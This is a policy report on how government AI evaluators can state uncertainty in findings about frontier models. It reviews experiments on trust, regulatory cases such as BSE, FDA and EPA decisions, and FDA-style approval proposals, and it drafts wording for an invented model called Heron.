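The panel must produce an annual report that is, in a phrase borrowed from the climate panel, policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the founding resolution does not provide for governments to approve the text. The panel therefore resembles the *International AI Safety Report* more than the IPCC. It covers a wider subject than that report, including AI's benefits and its effects on inequality, and nearly every country has a vote in the body that appoints its members.

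The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026), its main message is that countries will not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and cooperation. UN News (2026) reported that the panel also found that AI companies carry out many safety assessments of their own technology and that stronger independent evaluation is necessary. That finding supports the case for government AI evaluators but does not help them judge any particular model.

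According to the United Nations, Amandeep Singh Gill, its envoy for digital technologies, said the realities the panel's report describes, such as displaced workers and widening inequality, were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel assesses existing research but does not repeat the studies, so "verified" is too strong a word for its preliminary, 59-page report.

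## Experiments on whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experiments can show whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in an assessor, which polls like those about the FDA in 2020 can't. Researchers randomly assign people to read a message with or without the uncertainty stated, so they can attribute a consistent difference in trust to the wording.

Most of these experiments report the difference in trust as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. At a *d* of 0.2, which is small, a random person from the more trusting group would give a higher score than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. At a *d* of 0.5, this would happen about 64% of the time.

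### How readers understand probability words

In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues showed 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities they thought the likelihood terms conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even from people who had the official definitions in front of them. A 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries found the same. In an example from Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of people who read that heat waves were "very likely" to become more frequent took this to mean about 70%, not the intended 90% or more.

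Printing the numerical range beside the IPCC's probability words raised the share of readings that matched the IPCC's meaning from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. For the most extreme words, the share doubled. But most people still chose a probability outside the range they had just read.

Careless answers may explain part of the pull towards the middle, because anyone who answers at random will almost always give too low a number for "very likely". The misreading can still lead to a wrong decision. If an evaluator writes "very unlikely" to mean 5%, but an official with a 20% threshold reads it as 30%, she will hold back a model that she should release by her own values.

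*Unlikely* and *a small chance* can describe the same probability, but *unlikely* makes people think of reasons why something won't happen, while *a small chance* makes them think of reasons why it might. Marie Juanchich, a psychologist at the University of Essex, and her colleagues compared such phrases in eight experiments with more than 4,000 people in Britain, published as *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that negative wording made readers more inclined to think that scientists were divided or that a prediction was implausible. Southwood's group used negative wording when it called BSE "most unlikely" to affect human health, so its readers may have thought more about why beef was safe than about how the group could be wrong.

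### Numerical ranges and vague caveats

The most useful experiments on trust compare different ways of admitting the same uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, began with 1,122 people in an online study. Each read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that figure, some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7. Across the three topics, the averages were:

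| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers. The vague caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. It is reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it might be wrong, and without a range, a reader can't tell how wrong it might be.

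Three more online experiments gave broadly similar results. In the second, the width of the range had little effect on trust, as did the choice between "slightly" and "a lot" higher or lower. The third used a news report that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Showing this wide range beside the central figure did not significantly reduce trust. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust either, but only because readers did not notice that it expressed uncertainty. The fourth, with 1,050 people chosen to resemble the British population, used figures on migration. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

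Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found that a range slightly lowered trust in the number (*d* = −0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in its source (*d* = −0.03). The vague caveat lowered trust more, both in the number (*d* = −0.55) and in its source (*d* = −0.21). Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in any of the experiments.

The researchers then ran a test in a live article on the BBC News website. On 15 October 2019, readers saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment, which gave the rate as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered the survey, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians who produced it just as much as other readers did. The respondents were volunteers, about three-quarters were men, and a similar share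 had degrees. They also already trusted the statisticians a good deal, and few people feel strongly about a difference of 0.2 percentage points in unemployment.

Results were much the same for a more alarming subject. Early in the pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no significant effect on trust in its producers. A vague caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12. The team overlapped with that of the first study, so this work extends the earlier findings more than it independently replicates them.

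Evaluators also have to make forecasts, and the evidence on whether admitting uncertainty in forecasts reduces trust is less consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite another team's study in which people expressed less trust in scientists generally after seeing predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. In Kerr and colleagues' second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, showing a range around predicted deaths did not significantly reduce trust, but they asked about trust in the people responsible for the number, not in scientists generally.

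### Gaps, disagreements and readers' beliefs

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 experiments and distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty: error ranges and probabilities, gaps in knowledge, the general point that science is provisional, and disagreement among experts. Most of the harmful effects came from experiments on disagreement, which never had a positive effect. Error ranges had only positive effects or none.

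The earlier conclusion about error ranges now looks slightly too favourable. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles and found that reporting error ranges made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.15) but did not reduce credibility. Reporting disagreement had a similar effect on attitudes (−0.12), while admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (0.09). These effects are so small that an evaluator should not choose its wording to gain or avoid them.

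The results on disagreement complicate Oppenheimer and colleagues' advice that the IPCC tell governments where experts disagree. A 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, offers a partial solution. It describes research in which a source was less credible when half the experts asserted a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Evaluators who agree on how little they know should therefore say so jointly. If they are split, as the FDA's staff were over aducanumab, they should report the split and accept the loss of trust, because readers who later discover a hidden disagreement have a much better reason for distrust.

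The broadest recent evidence is *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 28 studies. It found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies had individually found no effect. The result held in the seven studies without major flaws in their method. But most of the 28 used invented communicators, and people may judge a made-up agency more gently than one they already dislike.

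An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, gave Americans evidence that either supported or contradicted what they already believed about COVID-19 vaccines (600 people) or extreme weather (1,001 people). Stating uncertainty reduced trust when the evidence supported their beliefs and increased it when the evidence contradicted them. If this holds for AI, hedging a report that a model is dangerous would reduce trust somewhat among people who already feared the model and increase it somewhat among enthusiasts. The migration experiment showed no such pattern, possibly because its figures did not really challenge anyone's beliefs.

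Sceptical readers also respond well to balanced information. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, rewrote two official texts to cover risks as well as benefits, state the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings. Among 1,959 unvaccinated British adults, trust in the original and balanced texts about COVID-19 vaccines was about equal. Among 1,034 people who read about a new nuclear power station, trust was slightly higher for the balanced version (*d* = 0.17 for the information and 0.20 for its producers). In both experiments, people who had started out neutral or hostile trusted the balanced version more. Because the rewriting changed several things at once, the experiments can't show how much the uncertainty contributed.

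But people who read the original, one-sided text on nuclear power supported the new power station more, even though they trusted the text less. A minister who wants support for a decision this month may therefore prefer a one-sided text, even if it makes people trust the evaluator somewhat less.

### When the assessor turns out to be wrong

A confident statement may reduce trust later, when new evidence contradicts it. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that the government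 might be able to lift restrictions. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

The two groups trusted the representative equally before the bad news. Trust then fell in both, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34). The hedge helped even though 40% was also outside the stated range, so people seem to have given credit for the admission that the estimate might change. At the end, the two groups did not differ clearly in their intention to be vaccinated.

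Participants learned of the contradiction within minutes, and the hedged message differed from the confident one in several ways. Another experiment supports the main result, though. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Admitting uncertainty again protected trust when the finding later changed. Most of the earlier studies summarised by Batteux and colleagues had similar results. People blamed intelligence forecasters less for a terrorist attack if the forecasters had acknowledged uncertainty, and financial forecasters who were wrong lost more trust if they had not acknowledged it. A study of geological forecasts found no difference.

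The weather experiments by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc at the University of Washington come closer to a real decision, because participants had to act repeatedly and were penalized for mistakes. In three experiments reported in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, participants managed a company that salted roads before icy nights, across 120 trials. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they lost less trust when forecasts were wrong.

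A later version of the task shows how the probability helps. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports the costs 354 students faced. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. An unnecessary salting wasted $1,000, while a missed one cost $4,000 more than salting. *R* was therefore 4, and the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 20%. A manager who sees only a forecast of one degree above freezing can't tell whether the chance is 10% or 40%, and so can't tell whether to salt.

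Some students also received advice on whether to salt the roads, which resembles a verdict. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found that the students followed the advice less after many false alarms, but that slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved the students' decisions and led them to follow the advice more often. That is encouraging for an evaluator whose warnings will often not be followed by harm, although the students were playing for course credit and small prizes.

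### Ministers and companies as readers

None of these experiments tested a report on an AI model. In most of them, members of the public read one short message and had nothing at stake. A minister can question the evaluators, deals with them repeatedly and may have to defend the decision in Parliament. The road-salting task did involve repeated decisions, but its players learned the next morning whether they had been right. If a minister releases a model with an estimated 10% probability of being dangerous and nothing happens, that is weak evidence of whether the evaluators were any good, because a safe outcome was likely under their estimate.

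Another experiment tested trust in official radiation-protection agencies, which resemble government AI evaluators more closely. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, 2,169 people in Germany and Greece read about radio waves, with or without precautionary information. Average trust barely moved, from 4.44 out of 7 without the information to 4.42 with a simple version of it, but one measure of perceived risk rose from 3.90 to 4.26. Readers apparently took the precautions as a sign of danger but did not trust the agency less.

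Companies and campaigners may use a caveat to their own advantage. A tobacco company wrote in a 1969 internal memo, "Doubt is our product." Governments had a reason to wait as long as the safety of smoking seemed an open question, so the industry did not have to prove that smoking was safe. Opponents of climate policy later used the same approach.

Officials inside government can exaggerate uncertainty too. Philip Cooney, a former oil-industry lobbyist, was chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality from 2001 to 2005. In one climate report, he inserted "significant and fundamental" before the word "uncertainties". A congressional inquiry in 2007 counted at least 294 edits by Cooney and other council officials to a climate research plan, all of which exaggerated the uncertainty or played down people's role in warming. Such edits might delay limits on emissions. Yet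 in 2001 the same office had removed caution from the EPA's statements about New York's air, when that caution might have kept Wall Street closed.

Hiding uncertainty won't prevent this, because an opponent who finds the omission can attack the evaluator's honesty as well. But the evaluator can write caveats that are hard to misuse. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in three of ten independent runs. If the evaluator writes only that "these results are uncertain and should be treated with caution," a developer can dismiss the finding. It could instead report an observed success rate of 30%, with a 95% range of about 7% to 65%, and add that even at 7%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have roughly a three-in-four chance of getting in. The range is very wide, but a developer can't cite it as evidence that the model is harmless.

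Evaluators can't quantify every uncertainty. Nobody can calculate how much better a model would have done with another month of elicitation, so the evaluator has to describe that uncertainty in words and may lose a little trust. It should still state the reason for the uncertainty and its likely direction, for example that the testers had only five days and that more time would probably have revealed more ability. A developer can't easily use that caveat to reassure people, although campaigners may use it to demand endless testing. A decision rule set in advance for how much testing is enough would make both harder.

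The caveat should also be in the same sentence as the finding, because people tend to pass on the simpler message. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (2024) found that social media posts spread less when they expressed uncertainty. Headline writers dropped "highly uncertain" from the AI Security Institute's November letter, but they would find it harder to remove the range from an estimate of "7% to 65%" without changing the claim.

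Warning readers about a likely distortion can also help. In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues published an experiment with 2,167 Americans. Telling participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain almost disappeared if they also saw a misleading petition supposedly signed by over 31,000 dissenting scientists. A detailed warning about the petition preserved about two-thirds of the gain. An evaluator could explain in its summary why a failed attack does not show that a model is safe, before a company's press office claims it does.

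## What the cases share and where they differ

In the experiments, adding a numerical range barely reduced trust in the assessor. Real assessors have lost credibility for other reasons, and the ten episodes below differ in several ways that might help explain why.

| Case | Who assessed | Who decided | Public decision rule beforehand? | Could the assessor publish by itself? | How it stated uncertainty | Standing afterwards |
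|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British beef, 1989–96 | Southwood's working party | Agriculture ministers | No | Its report was public, but the group then finished its work | "Remote" risk, plus a warning that ministers dropped | Government lost credibility in 1996 |
| Older cattle, 2003–05 | Food Standards Agency | Ministers | An existing ban | Yes | Published its view of the risk | Most people consulted thought it independent |
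| New York air, 2001 | EPA staff | EPA head and White House | No, staff borrowed limits | No | Cautions in drafts, missing from releases | Internal watchdog found too little evidence |
| COVID-19 plasma, 2020 | FDA | FDA | Only "may be effective" | Yes, its reviews | Cautious memo, exaggerated announcement | Commissioner apologised |
| COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | FDA | FDA | Yes | Briefing papers yes, formal guidance no | Trial figures, debated in public | About seven in ten trusted its vaccine information |
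| Aducanumab, 2021 | FDA staff and outside advisers | FDA | Yes, but officials departed from it | Staff shared a briefing document with the company | Staff split, document tilted towards approval | Three advisers resigned, Congress investigated |
| Fine particles, 2018–26 | EPA scientists and outside advisers | EPA Administrator | A legal test without a number | Advisers met in public | Graded evidence and written reasons | Limit survived in court, advisers lost their posts |
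| Climate, IPCC | Volunteer scientists | Governments | No | Chapters yes, summaries no | Scales for likelihood and confidence | Glacier error deepened distrust and led to reforms |
| CAISI, 2025–26 | CAISI | Commerce Department and White House | No, the threshold is classified | No, officials reportedly paused its reports | Error bars and test conditions | Little visible influence on the June 2026 decisions |
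| AISI, 2023–26 | AISI | Developers | No | Publishes regularly, without a statute to protect it | Test conditions, but no probability in its November letter | MPs praised it, Anthropic reportedly withheld a model |

This report includes these cases because inquiries, lawsuits and internal emails documented them well. They do not prove causation. Failures are probably over-represented, since an assessment that goes smoothly rarely leads to an inquiry. The rows are also not independent, because the FDA and the EPA account for half of them.

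### Patterns and exceptions

The officials who lost the most public credibility had claimed more than they knew, as with British beef, New York's air and convalescent plasma. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range is a partial exception, because critics faulted the panel even though it had disclosed what the range left out. Still, none of the ten assessors clearly lost standing by admitting uncertainty. Turning out to be partly right did not help officials much. The EPA's claim about outdoor asbestos held up fairly well, and aducanumab may have worked, but critics judged both decisions by the evidence officials had at the time.

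A public rule seems to help when breaking it would be visible and embarrassing. The best comparison is between plasma and the vaccine, because the agency, commissioner, White House and year were the same. But the vaccine also had far stronger evidence, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Aducanumab is an exception, because the law gave officials another route to approval, which they took despite their own published guidance.

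The power to publish helped the Food Standards Agency in the case of older cattle, and EPA staff in New York lacked that power. But it was not enough by itself. Ministers misrepresented the Southwood report even though it was public, and the Food Standards Agency delayed naming supermarkets after the industry lobbied it.

Separating assessors from decision-makers explains less about how the cases turned out than one might expect. The FDA both assessed the vaccine and decided whether to allow it, and it handled the vaccine well. Southwood's group was separate from ministers but still worried about public spending. Credibility also did not guarantee influence. CAISI's published findings look sound, but they seem to have had little influence when officials restricted American models.

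### Findings or verdicts

Some scholars want experts to inform decisions and leave the verdicts to elected officials. The best known is the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whose *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes four roles for experts. A pure scientist stays out of the decision, and a science arbiter answers factual questions for the people making it. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option. An honest broker clarifies or widens the choice, much as a travel website lists the available flights without recommending a destination.

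Someone who sticks to the facts is closer to Pielke's science arbiter than to his honest broker, though people often use the second term. The AI Security Institute acted as an arbiter when it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its test network. As a broker, it would also have set out ministers' options, such as asking for a delay or for release to network defenders first, and the probable result of each. Ministers would find that more useful than a score, but testers may not know enough about policy to do it well.

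Pielke accepts open advocacy as part of a healthy democracy but objects to *stealth issue advocacy*, in which experts or politicians hide a preference behind science. The White House's edits in 2001 fit this description, because officials had the reopening of Wall Street in mind but the public heard only a claim about the air. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* notes that Pielke accuses the IPCC of the same fault, for slipping assumptions into its analysis.

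His remedy is to give arbitration and brokering to committees, because any one expert has biases and gaps in knowledge. The cases offer mixed support for this. Southwood's committee still failed to explain its reasoning. Tony Cox's committee on air pollution split, which left the EPA Administrator free to side with the members he preferred.

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free findings in another way. He replies to Rudner that scientists can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. They can give a range, state a condition or say only that something is possible, which lets them be honest about uncertainty even without a probability to report. He points to the IPCC's uncertainty guidance as the example to follow. An evaluator who doesn't know whether an AI model could defeat real defenders can follow this advice by reporting that the model took over undefended networks.

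Betz and Pielke are not close allies. In 2010 Pielke accused the climate scientists James Hansen and Stephen Schneider of mixing advocacy with science. In *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?*, Betz (2010) called the allegations "highly misguided". So someone can want findings free of values and still defend scientists who call for action.

Hedging can, however, make a finding less useful. "This model might help some attackers in some circumstances" is true beyond reasonable doubt but almost useless. A stronger claim would tell a minister more, but it would also be more likely to be wrong. How much evaluators say depends partly on how bad they think a mistake would be, so they still make a small value judgement. A hedge also works only if readers keep it when they repeat the finding, and ministers dropped Southwood's from their answers within three months.

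Heather Douglas's work on rat livers leads to a more basic objection, that values enter long before anyone writes a conclusion. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, made a related argument in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She distinguished ordinary research from *regulatory science*, which agencies and companies produce for legal purposes, often on a deadline and with limited knowledge. In her account, advisers negotiate the boundary between science and policy as they work rather than finding it ready-made.

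The dispute over fine particles supports Douglas and Jasanoff, because the two Administrators' ways of reading the studies guarded against different errors.

Some critics go further and argue that all analysis serves some constituency. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by 4S, a society for science studies, draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom to argue that analysts should therefore become "thoughtful partisans" who recognise whose interests their work supports and still try to help solve the public's problems. That may be good advice for a think tank, but a government tester that declared a side would give every developer an excuse to reject its results.

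The objections are right that evaluators can't keep values out entirely, but it doesn't follow that evaluators should give verdicts. Nobody has elected them to decide how many cyberattacks a country should risk. Deciding whether a test run counts as a success when the model got one small hint is a much smaller judgement, and evaluators can explain it in a footnote.

*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a middle position, arguing that experts can leave value judgements to decision-makers when the choice of method adds little uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. The vaccine trial came close to meeting both conditions, because counting infections left little room for judgement and advisers debated the figures in public. AI testing currently meets neither. Another week of elicitation can change a score, and Howard Lutnick exaggerated CAISI's findings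 about DeepSeek.

Reporting findings without a verdict also has a practical drawback, because people may take the evaluator's silence as clearance. None of the ten cases is a clear example, but the EPA's 2001 reassurance came close because it appeared to cover pollutants for which the agency had no results. An evaluator can reduce this risk by stating what it did not test and that it has not cleared the model.

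### One test result in four forms

In February 2027 an evaluator tests Heron, an invented model, on 40 different simulated company networks, with one attempt on each. Heron takes over four networks with its safeguards off and none with them on. The government has already defined a dangerous cyber ability as a true success rate above 5% on such networks.

To turn these counts into probabilities, the evaluator needs a starting assumption, for instance that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the test. Under that assumption, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^41, or about 12%, after 40 failures, and about 95% after four successes in 40 attempts. Other assumptions would give different figures, so the evaluator should publish the one it used.

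A *bare finding* could read:

> With its safeguards off, Heron took over 4 of 40 undefended test networks. Its true success rate on such networks is very likely (95%) above 5%, and probably between 4% and 23%. Confidence is medium, because testers had three weeks to improve Heron's tools and more time would probably have raised the score. With its safeguards on, Heron took over none, so there is a 12% chance that its true rate is above 5%. Confidence in that figure is low, because only six people tried to get round the safeguards. These findings apply to this version of Heron until 31 August 2027. Better tools or a way round the safeguards would change them. The evaluator has not cleared Heron for release.

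The evaluator here is responsible for its methods and wording, but not for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Whoever acts on the report decides that. In Britain this is the developer, because no minister has the power to stop a release.

A *threshold determination* compares the result with a criterion fixed in advance:

> Heron meets the published criterion for a high-risk cyber model. A model meets it if there is more than a 20% chance that it can take over more than 5% of the test networks with its safeguards off. The evaluator puts this chance at 95%, with medium confidence. The determination covers this version of Heron on undefended networks and lapses on 31 August 2027. The verdict would change only if all four takeovers had exploited faults in the simulation, because a single genuine takeover would still leave the chance at 39%.

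Whoever wrote the criterion is responsible for the value judgement in it. By the cost-ratio formula, a limit of 20% treats a false clearance as four times as bad as a false alarm. If elected officials chose the limit, voters can hold them accountable for it. OpenAI wrote the threshold for its own "Critical" rating, so a company made that judgement. The American government's threshold is classified, so outsiders can't examine it.

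A *conditional clearance* lets a release go ahead within limits while more evidence comes in:

> The government clears Heron for release until 31 August 2027, provided that the company keeps the safeguards on for every user and reports any bypass within 72 hours. With its safeguards on, Heron has a 12% chance of exceeding the 5% success rate, below the published limit of 20%. Confidence in this figure is low, so a new team will try to defeat the safeguards in May. The clearance covers only this version, and a confirmed bypass would suspend it.

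Officials who grant a conditional clearance are responsible for accepting the risk and for ending the clearance if its conditions aren't met. The FDA's slow withdrawal of Makena suggests that ending a clearance is harder than accepting the risk. An expiry date helps because the product then leaves the market unless officials act to keep it there.

With a *binding approval*, the law forbids release until a regulator agrees:

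> The regulator approves Heron for public release with its safeguards on. It accepts a 12% chance that Heron is dangerous in this form, though it has low confidence in that estimate. It treats a false clearance as four times as bad as a false alarm, so the highest chance of danger it will accept is 20%. Approval covers only this version and expires on 31 August 2027. The regulator will withdraw approval if a way around the safeguards is confirmed or a new estimate exceeds 20%. The company and members of the public may challenge this decision in court.

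The regulator is accountable to the legislature and the courts for the value judgement. Another regulator that set its limit at 5% would refuse Heron on the same evidence. If an approval gave only the test results, readers could not tell that the regulators disagreed because they had set different limits.

### Approval on the FDA model

Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that in October 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system modelled on the FDA. Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on drug-review deadlines, and Carson Ezell wrote the most careful study of the idea, *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system that requires experiments on a product and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results.

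Carpenter and Ezell warn that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons. The product is hard to define. Nobody can list its possible harms with reliable probabilities, as researchers can for many drugs. The harms may spread beyond the people who use the product. Many companies and users also shape what a model does after its developer has trained it. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of regulation first and improving the tests, but they do not permanently rule out approval.

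Heron illustrates the problem of defining what a verdict covers. It met a limit with its safeguards on but not with them off, so the regulator approved the model and safeguards in combination. Anyone who steals the weights and removes the safeguards has a dangerous model that the approval doesn't cover.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly finds that FDA methods transfer best to particular applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and does what its maker promises. For the underlying general-purpose models, it suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

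The institute also notes that a regulator's power to withhold approval produces knowledge as well as stopping bad products, because companies must provide evidence before they can sell. This benefit is often overlooked in safety debates, and the COVID-19 vaccine trials are a good example of it. Doctors and insurers are a further check because they can decline to prescribe or pay for an approved drug, as hospitals and Medicare did with aducanumab. AI has much less of this protection, because few buyers can judge a model's dangers and most of the harm may fall on other people.

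Approval also has drawbacks. In an online discussion of *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, one critic objected to treating the FDA as a model without asking whether it had done enormous harm to innovation. The two-month vaccine rule shows that delay can do real harm, since people were dying while the trials continued. AI Now concedes that the FDA's hurdles hinder competition, but a fair comparison would also count the delayed benefits.

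The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes government approval of AI models because it expects regulators to punish companies they dislike. But it thinks informal vetting may be worse. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, the company had no published standard to meet and no formal way to appeal. A statutory regulator would at least have to give reasons. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also criticised the episode and called the administration's approach volatile. The fine-particle case supports Cato's point about reasons, because written reasons allowed judges to uphold the limit after the EPA had turned against it. The aducanumab case shows that officials in a formal system can still change the question late in the process.

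The companies disagree about how much power an evaluator should have. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer could release it without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this rule would be weakest when the evaluator was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension as the default instead. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm, but neither obligation could undo a catastrophe.

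Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further by letting the government block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines tied to global revenue. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, if their developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The full framework, Anthropic (2026), adds that compliance with federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law. That would discourage companies from treating approval as the end of their responsibility. Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose, so legislators have reason to check whether each plan favors the company that wrote it.

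A third group of proposals would create an industry-funded body under government supervision, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed such a body in July 2026. Lawfare notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for the White House. WLF (2026), a legal group that favours free enterprise, argues that a private body can't constitutionally exercise executive power because the president has not properly appointed its officers. If courts accepted that argument, such a body could publish findings but probably not enforce a verdict.

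### What does not carry over to AI

The clearest difference is time. Drug reviews usually take months and follow years of trials, but the American AI testing scheme allows at most 30 days. An unsigned draft of the executive order had allowed 90, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The AI Security Institute's full sequence of tests could easily take all 30 days, leaving outside advisers no time to read the results.

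A short review therefore weakens two older safeguards, long follow-up and open criticism before the decision. Khan's extension would help with both when the evaluator needs more time. Without an extension, an evaluator could issue a preliminary finding at 30 days and state which tests are unfinished, although the developer would be free to release the model before they are done.

Evaluators also lack an agreed measure of harm. Vaccine trials count infections, and air-pollution studies count deaths. An AI benchmark is a substitute measure, like plaque in Alzheimer's disease, and researchers know even less about how well it predicts harm than they do about plaque. If the decision rule sets a published threshold on a poor benchmark, evaluators can apply it faithfully and still clear a dangerous model.

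*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common hazard scale, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would require its own safeguards, and agencies would publish the scale within six months. That timetable looks optimistic because evaluators have no accepted way to measure loss of control, whereas biologists know a good deal about how particular pathogens spread.

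Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, asks for public, standardised testing tools and benchmarks that outsiders can interpret. Taylor set up CAISI and now runs an AI company. Public tests would let others find mistakes, but developers could train their models to pass them, so evaluators would need to keep some tasks private. Khan adds that whoever defines a benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. She would accept technical help from developers but have a public body write the final version.

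A drug company that withholds data from the FDA can't sell its drug, but an AI company outside the European Union can usually decide whether a government evaluator sees its model. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes access that depends on the company's discretion, comes with a non-disclosure agreement and covers one release at a time. An evaluator's right to publish is much less useful under these conditions.

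Nguyen and colleagues would bind companies to several years of funding and access in one agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that companies use only internally. Their plan would spend company money on shared testing equipment and keep it away from the people who define "safe". Such a contract would be quicker to arrange than a law, but it would need the company's consent. The hazard-scale proposal would instead place independent examiners inside the companies, as the government does with large banks. Examiners would see problems earlier, but years of working beside the same staff could make them too sympathetic to the company, as Southwood thought the agriculture ministry had become to farmers.

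Some AI test results are kept secret because they could help someone attack a network, a reason for secrecy with no real equivalent in older cases such as asbestos. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies. Secrecy weakens the kind of public record that protected the fine-particle limit, because outsiders can't check evidence they aren't allowed to read.

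They would publish unclassified ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence and classify only the most dangerous details. They would set these tiers before the first sensitive result arrives, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has defined the limits. With only the ratings, the public would still have to take the evidence on trust, so the Federation of American Scientists would have outside research centres with secure facilities check the evaluation standards. This would replace some of the lost scrutiny, but a handful of cleared specialists can't do everything that journalists, rival scientists and judges do with an open record.

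Finally, a drug stays chemically the same after approval, but a developer can update a model every few weeks, and even unchanged weights can do more when someone builds better tools around them. A verdict on a model therefore goes out of date much faster than a verdict on a drug. Models are also harder to recall. AI Now notes that even the FDA has less power once a product is on sale, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

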